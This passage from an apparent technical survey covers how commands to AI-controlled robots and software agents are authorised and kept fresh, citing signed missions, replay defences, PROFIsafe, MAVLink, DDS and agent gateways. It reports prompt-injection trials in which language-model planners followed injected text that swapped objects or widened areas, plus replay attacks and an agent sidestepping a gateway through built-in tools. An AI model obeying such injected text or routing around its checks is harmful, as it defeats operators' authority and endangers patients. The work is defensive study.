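Chepuri and Srivastava's AuthGuard-R, published in September 2026, is the closest of these designs to the envelope in the example. A person confirms and signs a mission that specifies the robot, actions, objects, regions, numeric limits and expiry time. An AI model may help turn the person's request into these fields, but the software must ask the person to clarify anything ambiguous, such as "bring the package to the office" in a building with several offices.

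AuthGuard-R also labels each value with its source, such as the operator, a supervisor, a trusted sensor, a camera, a microphone, a retrieved document or the model itself. Only the operator or a supervisor can set the destination. A trusted sensor can update the robot's position. Text that the camera reads can inform the model's plan, but it can't change any field of the mission. This holds even when the text is accurate, such as a correct notice that a room is closed, because the label records only where a value came from.

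The authority check and the safety check are separate programs, and the robot moves only if both accept the action. If a nurse has authorised a drive to room 101, the robot can't go to room 103 instead, even along an empty corridor, and it can't drive to room 101 while a patient is in the way. The nurse's permission usually remains valid for the whole drive, but the path can become unsafe within a second, so the robot has to keep repeating the safety check as it moves.

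Chepuri and Srivastava tested the design on two small language models acting as the robot's planner. They gave each model a task and text that tried to change it, for example by swapping the object or extending the area. The models did not receive the signed mission. They tried six kinds of change, with ten runs of each. In half the trials, the injected text came from fixed templates. In the other half, a second copy of the same model rewrote the text after seeing the planner's response.

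| Planner | Injected text | Planner followed it | AuthGuard-R rejected the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

The planners followed the injected text in 109 of 240 trials, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 actions. The models differed in how well they resisted the attacks, which is a good reason not to rely on the planner to protect the mission. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted most attacks, swapped the object in all ten fixed-text runs.

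The evaluation is small and preliminary, as Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge, and used no robot or simulator. The 109 rejections show that the software represented those changes correctly, but not that it would withstand 109 different attacks, because a program that compares a destination with a list gives the same answer every time. The second model rewrote its text to fool the planner, but nobody tried to fool the gate itself, for instance by giving two boxes the same label. The test software assigned the source labels, so the trials don't show whether a real robot could track where each value came from.

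A gate could get a perfect score by rejecting everything, so the test also needs valid actions. Chepuri and Srivastava included seven, and the gate accepted all of them. But a gate that wrongly rejected one valid action in five would still accept seven in a row about 21% of the time, and that error rate would make the robot useless on a ward. A separate set of eleven handmade attacks supports the case for two checks. The safety check alone accepted all eleven, though the researchers had chosen attacks that were physically safe. The two checks together accepted none.

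The most useful result may be a failure in an early run, when the planner sent the robot back to its base and the gate accepted the action. The robot was supposed to return only when its battery was low, but the mission did not include that condition. Once the researchers added it, the gate rejected the same action.

### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key and that the message has not changed since it was signed, but not that the mission is a good idea. If the nurse taps room 110 instead of 101 and confirms, every check will pass and the robot will deliver the medicine to the wrong patient. The checks will also pass if a colleague uses the nurse's unlocked tablet, or if the doctor prescribed the wrong drug.

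An approver can also sign the wrong action because the screen displayed it misleadingly, as Morrison and Whiteside warn. If the AI server produces the text on the nurse's tablet, a compromised server could display "room 101" while asking for a signature on a command for room 103. The tablet should therefore generate its display directly from the data it is about to sign. Better still, a device that the AI server does not control should show the most important details.

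A compromised AI server can also misuse a genuine mission without breaking its rules, for example by driving the robot up and down the permitted corridor until 14:30. A narrow mission limits the damage, and the audit record helps people find out what happened, but neither prevents the first bad command within the mission.

The description of the action can be wrong too. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that their proofs assume the description matches the physical effect. If the software that translates the model's output has a bug, it might record "place the box on the tray" for a movement that drops the box beside it. The *HDP-P* package's example has the same weakness, because the calling program gives the checker the text "pick box from left", a force of 5 N and a speed of 0.2 m/s. The checker can compare those numbers with the limits, but only a sensor on the arm can show whether it presses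 with 5 N or 50 N. The motion controller and the safety controller therefore have to enforce the physical limits on the movement itself.

The robot's estimate of its own position may be wrong. If its navigation software places it at room 101 when it is outside room 103, the estimate matches the mission's destination and the robot hands the medicine to the wrong patient. All the signatures are valid, and the log will record a delivery to room 101. VDA's check of the starting point has the same limitation because it also relies on the robot's position estimate.

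The robot needs evidence that does not depend on that estimate. It could scan codes on the door of room 101 and on the patient's wristband, and compare both with the signed mission before it releases the box. If either doesn't match, it should keep the box and call a nurse.

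## Preventing old commands from being used again

The hospital robot could safely obey "drive forward at 0.6 m/s" at 14:05, when the corridor was empty, but if it obeyed the same signed message at 15:05, with a patient standing in the way, it could injure them. The robot therefore has to check that each command is fresh, meaning that the sender created it recently and the robot has not already acted on it.

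### Four events that look alike

| Event | Example | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious replay | An attacker records a command and sends it again an hour later | The robot has already used its number |
| Accidental repetition | The robot's receipt gets lost, so the server sends the command twice | The robot has already used its number |
| Late genuine command | A command waits in a network buffer for four seconds | Only its age, because its number is new |
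| Copy to another robot | The linen cart receives the hospital robot's command | The serial number in the command |

In all four cases the signature is valid. A signature depends on the key and the content of the message, which don't change with time or use, so checking it cannot stop a replay, a repetition or a late command. Signing does help against a command copied to another robot, because the signed serial number won't match that robot's. Chepuri and Srivastava also suggest naming the robot's class or capabilities, in case someone moves the software to a stronger machine.

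A replayed command and one repeated by accident can be identical bit for bit, and the robot should not act on either. If the receipt for a completed handover is lost and the server repeats the command, the robot should reply "already done" rather than "rejected", which could lead the server to send the command again with a new number.

The harm from repeating a command also depends on how the command describes the movement. "Drive to the door of room 101" is harmless the second time, because the robot is already there. "Drive forward 1 m" moves the robot 2 m if the command arrives twice.

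### Five defences and their weaknesses

| Defence | What the robot checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | The number is higher than the last one accepted | A restart can erase the last number |
| Timestamp | The time in the message is close to the robot's own | Either clock may be wrong |
| Single-use random value | The value has never appeared before | The robot has to remember every value |
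| Challenge and response | The message contains a random number the robot has just issued | It needs a round trip |
| Expiry time | The stated time has not passed | It needs a clock and permits reuse until then |

A counter uses the fewest resources of these methods and needs no clock. But if the robot restarts and its counter resets to zero, it will accept commands that someone recorded before the restart. The counter also returns to zero when it runs out of numbers, which at 50 commands a second takes 22 minutes for a 16-bit counter and 2.7 years for a 32-bit one. A counter can't detect delay either. If command 58 spends a minute in a buffer and no later command overtakes it, the robot will still accept it because its number is new.

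Timestamps reveal delay, but a robot whose clock is five minutes slow will accept commands that are five minutes old, and if its clock is five minutes fast, it will reject everything. An attacker may also interfere with the clocks. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) lists this among the threats to its control system for military uncrewed vehicles. The system's replay protection relies on the clocks never drifting too far apart.

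Random values need no clock either, but the robot has to store every value it receives. At 50 commands a second and 16 bytes per value, that takes 23 megabytes in an eight-hour shift and 11.5 gigabytes in a year of 4,000 hours. Adding a maximum age solves this. If the robot rejects every command older than 100 milliseconds, it only has to remember the values from about the last five commands. Rebolo and colleagues use a similar combination, in which each vehicle rejects messages outside a 400-millisecond window and drops duplicates within it.

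Challenge and response rejects a command recorded yesterday because it contains yesterday's random number. Spot's software stop uses a challenge for its check-ins. Each challenge adds a round-trip delay, which Rebolo and colleagues measured at 5.5 milliseconds over Wi-Fi and 840 to 968 milliseconds over a tactical radio. If the hospital robot needed a new challenge for every command, it would travel about half a centimetre during each round trip over Wi-Fi and almost a metre over the radio.

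A method with less overhead is to use a challenge only once, when the connection starts, to agree on a new secret key, and to use a counter after that. If the robot restarts, it agrees on another key, so recordings of old commands no longer match and can't be reused.

Challenges can also limit a command's age without synchronised clocks. The robot puts a new random number in each status report, and the server copies the latest one into its next command. The robot records when it issued each number by its own clock, and a command cannot be older than the number it contains.

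### Fifty commands a second

Suppose the server sends the hospital robot 50 speed commands a second, each with a number and the time it was created. A command normally takes 5 milliseconds to arrive. The robot accepts a command if its number is higher than that of the last accepted command and its age is below a maximum. The robot follows each accepted command until a newer one replaces it. If the command reaches the maximum age first, the robot brakes.

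A shorter maximum age reduces the stopping distance but causes more needless stops. The figures in the table are for a robot moving at 1 m/s, with 1% of commands lost at random. The distance is measured from where the robot was when the server created the last command that arrived.

| Maximum age | Distance until standstill | Losses in a row that stop the robot | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
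| 50 ms | 0.30 m | 2 | About 18 an hour |
| 100 ms | 0.35 m | 4 | About one every 560 hours |
| 400 ms | 0.65 m | 19 | Practically none |

A maximum of 100 milliseconds looks best here. Wi-Fi losses tend to come in bursts, so the real number of needless stops would be higher. The hospital should measure it before choosing a value.

The next table shows what happens to the robot over about a tenth of a second. The server creates command 501 at time zero and another every 20 milliseconds.

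| Time | What arrives | Age | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 501 | 5 ms | Accepts it |
| 25 ms | Nothing, because the network dropped 502 | | Keeps following 501 |
| 45 ms | 503 | 5 ms | Accepts it and notes the missing number |
| 65 ms | Nothing, because 504 is running late | | Keeps following 503 |
| 85 ms | 505 | 5 ms | Accepts it |
| 105 ms | 506 | 5 ms | Accepts it |
| 110 ms | 504 | 50 ms | Rejects it, because 504 is lower than 506 |
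| 115 ms | 505 again, from an attacker | 35 ms | Rejects it, because 505 is lower than 506 |

The server doesn't need to resend command 502, because 503 has already replaced it. The delayed command 504 and the replayed command 505 are both less than 100 milliseconds old, so a robot that checked only their age would accept them. If 504 set the speed to 1 m/s and 506 reduced it for the doorway, accepting 504 after 506 would make the robot speed up again.

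The age check is just as necessary. Suppose the Wi-Fi fails for two seconds after command 506, and the access point stores the next 100 commands and then delivers them at once. Their numbers are new and in the right order, so a robot that checked only the counter would accept every one. A robot that also checks age accepts only the last five. By then it has been stationary for more than a second, because it started braking when command 506 reached its maximum age.

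Clock error changes these results. If the robot's clock is 30 milliseconds slow, it follows commands for up to 130 milliseconds, which adds 3 cm to the stopping distance. If its clock is 100 milliseconds fast, every command looks too old, so the robot does not move.

The right maximum also depends on the network. In tests by Rebolo and colleagues, messages to the vehicle took 3 to 5 milliseconds over Wi-Fi, well within their 400-millisecond window. Over the tactical radio, a message took about 400 milliseconds, as long as the window. They recommend driving the vehicles over faster links and keeping the radio for coordination between commanders.

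### Lease numbers on Spot

A simple counter works when only one program sends commands. When control passes from one program to another, the robot also has to reject late commands from the previous program. Spot does this with the numbers in its leases.

Each lease contains a list of numbers. Spot's lease service issues the first number, and each program that delegates control adds another to the end. The software library also creates a sub-lease for every command. Spot compares two leases by reading their lists from left to right. At the first difference, the lease with the higher number outranks the other. In Boston Dynamics' example, [6,1] outranks [5,13] because 6 is higher than 5.

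Suppose the AI server is controlling a robot with this system under lease 5, and its latest command is [5,13]. A technician takes over with lease 6 and sends [6,1]. If the server's next command, [5,14], arrives afterwards, the robot rejects it. With one shared counter, the technician would first have to find out the server's latest number, and the robot would accept the server's commands again once their numbers passed the technician's.

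Each lease also carries an epoch, a label for one continuous run of numbering. Spot compares leases only within the same epoch and rejects leases from any other. Without the epoch, an old lease numbered [6,1] would outrank the new owner's [1,1] if the numbering restarted from 1.

A lease contains no time, so the robot cannot use it to detect a late command from an owner that is still in control. An owner that loses contact can also recover its lease if it returns before another program takes over. Commands it sent before the gap would then still have a valid lease. Commands therefore need a short expiry time, which Boston Dynamics recommends for other reasons.

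### Remembering finished missions

The robot also has to keep a record of which missions have ended. Suppose the nurse's signed mission 4417 is valid until 14:30 and the robot completes it at 14:12. The mission would still pass the signature and expiry checks for the next 18 minutes. If the AI server restarts during that time and resubmits its old list of jobs, a robot without this record could start the same delivery again.

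Chepuri and Srivastava's AuthGuard-R keeps a registry that lists each mission as issued, active, completed, revoked or expired. They analyse replay as a game. An attacker watches a mission until it ends, keeps the signed mission and everything the robot did, and wins if the robot ever accepts the same mission again. If the registry is correct and permanent, and the software rejects every mission listed as completed, revoked or expired, their theorem gives the attacker's chance of winning as

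Adv = 0

Chepuri and Srivastava prove in one step that an attacker has exactly zero chance of reusing a command from a finished mission. The software looks up the mission before it considers any action, finds that the mission is over and rejects the action, so breaking the cryptography would not help the attacker. For forged missions, they can show only that the chance of success is negligible, because someone could in principle guess a signature.

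The theorem nearly restates its own assumptions, but it makes clear that the one that matters is that the registry never returns to an earlier state. Suppose the robot saves a backup at 14:00, completes the mission at 14:12, crashes at 14:15 and restores the backup. The registry now lists mission 4417 as unfinished, and the robot will accept it again. A random value in the mission doesn't help, because the restored registry has no record that the value was used. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest stable storage, a counter that can only go up, or a trusted record on another machine. The expiry time also limits the damage, because after 14:30 a robot with a correct clock rejects the mission whatever the registry contains.

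The designer has to decide whether the robot records a medicine handover before or after it happens. If the robot records it afterwards and loses power in between, it may hand over the medicine twice. If it records the handover first, a power cut may leave the patient without a dose. A missed dose is often easier to put right than a double one, so the robot should usually record the handover first and have a nurse check after any restart.

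A record of completed steps also catches repeated steps that freshness checks cannot. If the AI model receives no confirmation that a handover succeeded, it may propose the handover again, and the server will sign a new command with a new number and the current time. This command will pass every freshness check, so only a record that the mission's single handover has already happened will stop it.

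There is little experimental evidence. Only one of Chepuri and Srivastava's handmade attacks was a replay. The system rejected it, which shows that the lookup works but not that the registry would survive a crash.

### PROFIsafe

PROFIsafe is a protocol for sending safety messages, such as a stop signal from a scanner, over an ordinary factory network. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) lists the errors it has to detect. A message can get lost, arrive twice, arrive late or out of order, contain wrong data or reach the wrong device. Four measures deal with these:

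- Each message has a 32-bit "monitoring number", so the receiver notices repeated, missing or reordered messages.
- A watchdog timer puts the device into its safe state if no new valid message arrives in time.
- Each connection has a unique "codename", so a device notices a message meant for another.
- A 32-bit checksum reveals changed data.

The sender and receiver each generate the monitoring number and include it in the checksum, without ever sending it over the network. If their numbers differ, the checksum doesn't match. The designers made the number much longer than the single bit, flipped with each message, that would have been enough in theory, because network switches can store old messages and release them later.

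After a communication error, the system switches to safe values, which are normally all zeros and cut the power. A person usually has to acknowledge the error before operation resumes. According to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, undetected transmission errors cause fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, under 1% of what SIL 3 allows for a whole safety function.

The watchdog adds to the stopping distance. To find the longest response time, designers add the worst normal delays of all the parts to the extra time one failed part could take before its watchdog reacts. Suppose the normal delays total 60 milliseconds, including 20 for a part whose watchdog reacts after 50. If that part fails, it adds 30 milliseconds, so the response time is 90 milliseconds. The hospital robot would travel 9 cm before it began to brake.

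That failure rate applies only to accidental errors, not to deliberate attacks. The checksum uses no secret key, so anyone who knows the method and the connection's settings can calculate a correct one for any message. Repeating an old message would normally fail because the monitoring number has changed, but an attacker who can calculate the checksum can create a new message instead.

PROFIsafe therefore relies on keeping attackers off the network. Its messages have to stay inside a security zone, behind gateways with firewalls and encrypted connections. The hospital robot's AI server should be outside that zone, because an attacker who took over a server inside it could send safety messages without breaking any cryptography.

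### MAVLink 2 signing

MAVLink is a message protocol for drones and other small uncrewed vehicles. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes an optional 13-byte addition to each version 2 message, containing a number for the communication link, a 48-bit timestamp and a 48-bit signature. The sender calculates the signature from the message and a secret key that both sides hold. Signing protects against attackers who don't have the key, but any device with the key can imitate any other, so someone who stole one tablet containing it could command the vehicle.

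Each message's timestamp counts 10-microsecond steps since the start of 2015. It also works as a counter, so each sender must raise it by at least one with every message, even if that puts it ahead of the real time. The receiver rejects a message if the signature is wrong, if the timestamp is older than the last one from the same sender on the same link, or if the timestamp is more than a minute behind the receiver's own timestamp.

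These rules stop most replays, but their one-minute age limit is far too long for the hospital robot. After a break in the connection, the first command to arrive could be 59 seconds old and still be accepted. A developer would have to add a much shorter limit, such as the 100 milliseconds in the example.

The protection also depends on keeping the timestamp across restarts. MAVLink recommends saving it at least once a minute and, on startup, using the saved value or the system clock, whichever is later. MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)* leaves developers to write the code that saves and reloads it.

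PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* shows how replay protection can fail. PX4, an open-source autopilot, saves the timestamp when someone sets the key and again during a proper shutdown. Most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery, so the saved value usually stays at the date of the last key setup. If the drone then starts without a reliable clock, it may accept messages recorded months after that date, until it gets the correct time. Chepuri and Srivastava's theorem has to rule out this rollback. A drone can soon get the time from GPS, but a robot in a hospital corridor probably can't. Signing is also off by default in PX4.

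### DDS Security

The Data Distribution Service (DDS) is a messaging standard that carries data between programs in many robots, including many that use ROS 2. Its security extension is more elaborate than MAVLink's. When two programs connect, each sends the other a random challenge and signs both, so an attacker can't connect by replaying a recording of an earlier connection. The messages that follow have separate protection.

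Lauser, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distribution and Redistribution*, analysed both stages with Tamarin, a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for possible attacks. They found that the encryption stage was vulnerable to replay and demonstrated the attack on OpenDDS, an open-source version of DDS. The attack shows that old messages can be replayed even when the connection itself was freshly established. An earlier formal analysis, which modelled the whole protocol in less depth, had not found it.

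Developers can protect whole messages or only the data inside them. The sequence number is outside that data, so protecting only the data does not prove that a number belongs to the data it arrived with. OMG (2023), the body that publishes the standard, points out that several receivers may also share one sender's key. Any of them could then imitate the sender unless the developer turns on a stronger setting that proves a message's origin. Version 1.2 of the standard, from 2024, added a common way to change the keys during operation.

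| | PROFIsafe | MAVLink 2 signing | DDS Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Monitoring number and watchdog | Rising timestamp, with a limit of one minute | Challenges when the connection starts |
| Secret key | None | One key that all devices share | Separate identities, then shared message keys |
| Weak point for a robot | An attacker inside the network | Late commands and lost timestamps | Replay of later messages |

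None of the three would be enough for the hospital robot's movement commands. The robot's developers should put the command number and the time inside the signed command and have the command layer check both, whichever protocol carries the message.

### Cranes that restarted after an emergency stop

Some industrial machines have lacked these checks. For *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications* (2019), Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro tested handheld radio controllers for cranes and hoists. Products from all seven manufacturers they tested accepted replayed commands. With the operators' permission, the researchers also tested machines at construction sites and factories, where they moved full-sized cranes. In every case they could switch the machine back on after the operator had triggered an emergency stop.

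The controllers' safety features included a fixed code shared by each transmitter and its receiver. The code was meant to stop neighbouring controllers from interfering with each other, and every message contained it. The command to start the machine had no more protection than other commands. One manufacturer used a rolling code, a number that changes with every message, but the receiver never checked it. Andersson and colleagues write that most car locks and garage doors were better protected.

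The stop signals had no special protection either. An attacker could sabotage a machine by repeating a stop signal indefinitely to keep the machine out of use or make it look faulty.

These results are from 2019, when some manufacturers had already released fixes, so they don't show whether new products are vulnerable. But the equipment lasts a long time. One factory had fitted a radio controller to its crane in 2012 and had not modified it since. Updating a receiver can mean climbing to the top of the crane and opening the case, so some of the vulnerable controllers are probably still in use.

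### Moves, stops and resets need different rules

| Message | If the robot obeys an old one | If the robot rejects a genuine one |
|---|---|---|
| Move | It may hit someone | It waits |
| Stop | It blocks the corridor | It may hit someone |
| Reset or start | It may move while someone is freeing a trapped tube | Somebody has to try again |

Applying the 100-millisecond limit to every message would make the stop less reliable. Suppose the clock in the nurse's wireless handset is one second slow. The robot would reject every stop command from the handset as too old but still accept movement commands from the AI server, whose clock is correct. It would keep driving even if the nurse pressed the button repeatedly.

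MAVLink's rules could produce a similar failure. A device that receives a correctly signed message with a later timestamp adopts that timestamp. If one trusted device's clock is an hour fast, its messages move the robot's timestamp an hour ahead. A handset switched on afterwards is then more than a minute behind, so the robot discards its stop command. The handset catches up only when it receives a signed message from the robot, so a handset that can only transmit would never catch up.

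One solution is for the robot to obey any stop command that has a valid signature and names the right robot, whatever its age. The robot can stop first, then check how old the message was and report anything suspicious. An attacker with a recorded stop could then halt the robot at will, but someone close enough to transmit a stop can usually also jam the Wi-Fi, which would halt any robot that brakes when its commands expire. The main difference is that a replay is harder to notice than jamming. Andersson and colleagues point out that a successful replay looks like a genuine transmission and is very hard to trace.

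Even when signing is on, PX4 accepts unsigned collision warnings and reports of nearby aircraft, because some of the devices that send them cannot sign. That is defensible for a drone, which might otherwise miss a real warning. On a hospital ward, the same exception would let any phone on the network block the corridor by sending a false warning.

It is usually better for the robot to stop when a regular "all clear" message ends than to rely on a stop message getting through. Certified wireless handsets, PROFIsafe and Spot's software stop all work this way. Strict checks then make the robot stop more readily, because it treats an old or damaged all-clear as missing. If a handset's clock is wrong, the robot won't start, so staff discover the fault at the beginning of the shift instead of during an emergency. The all-clear needs a signature, a sequence number and a short maximum age, because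 a replayed one could keep the robot moving after the nurse has pressed the stop button.

The stop also has to work when the checking software fails. AuthGuard-R rejects ordinary actions if its clock or registry is unavailable, so Chepuri and Srivastava propose authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help. An old command to return to a safe position could drive the robot into someone, so it should have the same age limit as any other movement command.

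Resets need the strictest check. Each time the robot stops, it can generate a new random number and accept only a signed reset that contains it. The robot will then reject a recording of yesterday's reset because the number is wrong. The delay from exchanging these messages doesn't matter, because someone has to inspect the robot first anyway. For an emergency stop, a reset button on the robot's body is better, because the person pressing it can see whether a colleague's hand is next to the wheel.

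## How these controls differ from those for software agents

Most of the methods for signing, dating and numbering commands come from ordinary computing. Developers now use them to control software agents, which are AI models that edit files, send emails or change settings on a company's servers. A hospital that already runs such agents might want to use the same controls for its robots. Some would work well, but others depend on conditions that hold for files but not for a moving robot arm.

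### How developers control a software agent

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has most of the usual controls for software agents. Users can write rules that allow or forbid certain commands, and can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad command can't reach anything important. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, by default, the agent asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, and that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention.

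Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that replaces asking the user for approval. The check blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user. If the agent damages a file despite the check, the developer can often restore an earlier version.

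Companies also need to know who authorized an agent's action. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft on this problem, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update, the project would adapt existing login standards such as OAuth and OpenID Connect, and study logs that trace an action through the agent to the person who gave it permission.

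### aiAuthZ

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, combines several of these controls in a gateway, a program that runs on a separate computer and decides which of an agent's actions may go ahead. It works like this:

1. The user sends the agent a message. The user's device signs it with a secret key, and the signature covers the user's identity, the session, a hash of the message, a single-use random value and the time.
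2. The gateway checks the signature and confirms that it has never seen the random value. It also rejects the message if the timestamp is outside a set window, which is 300 seconds by default.
3. When the AI model wants to use a tool, for example to send an email, its request must name the user's latest verified message. The request then gets that user's permissions, even if the model has read a text that claims to come from someone more senior.
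4. The gateway checks whether the user's role may use this tool, whether details such as the file path or recipient are acceptable, and whether the tool has reached its usage limit.
5. It records the decision in a log where each entry contains a hash of the one before, so later changes to the log are detectable.

Kodathala tried eight attack scenarios on 15 AI models. One model refused all eight, while the weakest of those that completed the set refused only 38%. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. Kodathala notes that a rule denying a tool is expected to block it, so the useful result is that the outcome no longer depends on the model. In a banking test, the gateway stopped seven actions that would have served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

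The gateway can only control actions that pass through it. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in tools switched on, the model used those and never contacted the gateway. The equivalent on the hospital robot would be a second route to the motors, such as a maintenance port that bypasses the command layer.

### Refusing a command in mid-movement

When aiAuthZ blocks an email, the email stays unsent. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a denied software action leaves nothing physical behind, whereas a robot whose action is denied still has joint positions, contact forces and people nearby. If the command layer refuses the hospital robot's next movement while it is holding a box over a patient, the robot is left holding the box there. A walking humanoid may fall if its next step is refused.

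A refusal therefore has to come with an alternative for the robot, such as a planned exit state. In *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), the checking software can authorise an action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or pass the question to a person, and its record of the decision includes any fallback.

Stopping on the spot is not always a good fallback. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, some on overpasses, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions but no injuries, and said police suspected a system failure. According to TechNode (2026), industry analysts thought a fault in cloud communication or in the cars' algorithms might have triggered a "safe stop", but the cause was still under investigation. If they were right, each car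 did roughly what its designers intended, and the problem was that so many stopped at once in bad places.

Driving on after a collision can do more harm than stopping. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a collision in San Francisco in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless car. The driverless car braked hard but hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the person forward. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

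### Undoing a movement

A developer can undo a software agent's bad edit by restoring the old file. A robot has to undo a mistake with another movement, such as putting a box back on a tray, and that movement can also go wrong.

Qin and colleagues tested a supervising layer for robots in 1,000 randomised simulations. It intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and 90.7% of its recoveries succeeded. When conditions changed during a task, the simulated robot carried on unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without supervision. Systems that only checked actions beforehand intercepted unauthorised ones just as well, but detected none of the problems that arose later. The tests used no physical robot, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real recoveries would work. The results still illustrate why one check is often enough for a database change that takes milliseconds but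 not for a robot lift that takes 20 seconds.

A robot cannot undo an impact with a recovery movement. A sandbox is also harder to build for a robot, because a simulation only approximates the ward and a fence would keep out the patients the robot is supposed to serve. Alt and colleagues add that withdrawing a faulty AI model from a fleet may mean sending people to robots in many warehouses, hospitals and homes. Keeping every robot permanently online would avoid some of those visits but would give attackers a way in.

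### What happens during the check

A 300-second window is reasonable for a request to edit a file, because the file will usually be the same five minutes later. At 1 m/s, the hospital robot could travel 300 m in that time. The single-use value would not reveal that a command had been delayed. The window would still suit the nurse's signed mission, since a patient who needed medicine five minutes ago probably still needs it, but the robot's movement commands need the shorter limit of about 100 milliseconds.

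The check itself can also take too long. aiAuthZ's 0.03 milliseconds would be negligible on a robot, but more thorough checks are slower. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gateway for AI agents that manage cloud computing. Before each change, the gateway looks up the current state of the system and creates a temporary credential for that action. This typically added 28 milliseconds on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, and 137 milliseconds on Amazon's cloud. The slowest 1% of checks on Amazon's cloud took at least 284 milliseconds.

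A cloud server can safely wait for the answer, but the hospital robot would travel 14 cm in 137 milliseconds. The robot also receives a new movement command every 20 milliseconds, so commands would pile up behind even the 28-millisecond check unless the gateway handled several at once. He and Yu recommend their design for risky, infrequent actions and say it is unsuitable for very fast control loops. On a robot, checks like these belong at the start of a mission.

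### Approving fifty commands a second

At 50 commands a second, a two-minute delivery takes 6,000 commands, so the nurse can't approve each one. People struggle to review even the far smaller number of commands from software agents. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a number the hospital robot would reach in one second if every command needed approval.

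The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But the company's usage data show a similar pattern. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval and 3% of individual permission requests. Part of that gap may exist because plans more often differ from what the user wanted, not because users read them more carefully. Still, a nurse can judge "take box 88231 to room 101 by 14:30, at up to 0.8 m/s" but not a stream of wheel speeds. This is another reason for the nurse to approve missions and their limits instead of single commands.

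Requests for approval can overwhelm the people who answer them, even when each robot sends them only occasionally. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog that delayed cars and added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also hit mobile phone networks.

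A hospital could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If 20 robots request approval at once and one nurse spends 30 seconds on each request, the last robot waits 10 minutes for an answer. Each robot needs somewhere safe to wait and a rule for what to do if nobody answers.

### When the robot's record is wrong

aiAuthZ compares a payment's recipient with a list of approved recipients, and for that purpose the list is correct by definition. A robot's record of a corridor is only an estimate from its sensors.

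In Or's example, a warehouse robot is driving at 1.2 m/s. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a 0.2 m margin, it needs 0.95 m to stop. Its view is obstructed, so it can rely on only 0.8 m of clear space, but an out-of-date map shows the aisle as free. The AI model proposes a shortcut. A filter for harmful instructions accepts it because fetching a pallet isn't malicious, and the motion controller accepts it because it uses the same map. Every program keeps running normally while the robot drives towards something it can't detect, which Or calls a silent failure.

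One remedy is to allow an action only if it would be acceptable in every situation that fits the sensor data. If U is the set of those situations and c_k(a, s) is positive when action a would break rule k in situation s, the condition is

max c_k(a, s) ≤ 0, over all rules k and all s in U

This method also works for authority checks. Suppose the doors of rooms 101 and 103 are 4 m apart and the robot estimates that it is at room 101. If the estimate can be wrong by at most 1 m, the robot can only be at room 101 and may hand over the medicine. If it can be wrong by 5 m, the robot might be at room 103, so it should keep the medicine until it has scanned the code on the door. Or's paper is a review without experiments. The method fails if the true situation is not among the possibilities considered. Cruise's software, for example, would have had to include a frontal collision among them.

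### Refuse on authority, never on safety

Under Morrison and Whiteside's rule, the Command Authority Envelope "fails closed on authority, never on safety". An unresponsive server is reason enough to refuse a command, but an emergency shutdown has to work even when every network and identity server is unreachable.

A wrongly refused delivery only makes the medicine late, but a robot that can't brake because a key has expired may hit someone. The scanner, the emergency stop button and the speed limit should therefore all work through the safety controller, which never reads the envelope.

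The exemption from the command layer's checks must apply to the safety controller, not to any message labelled "safety". Otherwise, an attacker could bypass the checks by putting that label on a "drive forward" command.

For robots, the rule must also require that losing authority ends the current movement in a planned way. Morrison and Whiteside wrote it for equipment such as turbines, and a turbine that rejects a new setting normally keeps running at the old one. A robot that did the same with a new speed would keep driving without permission.

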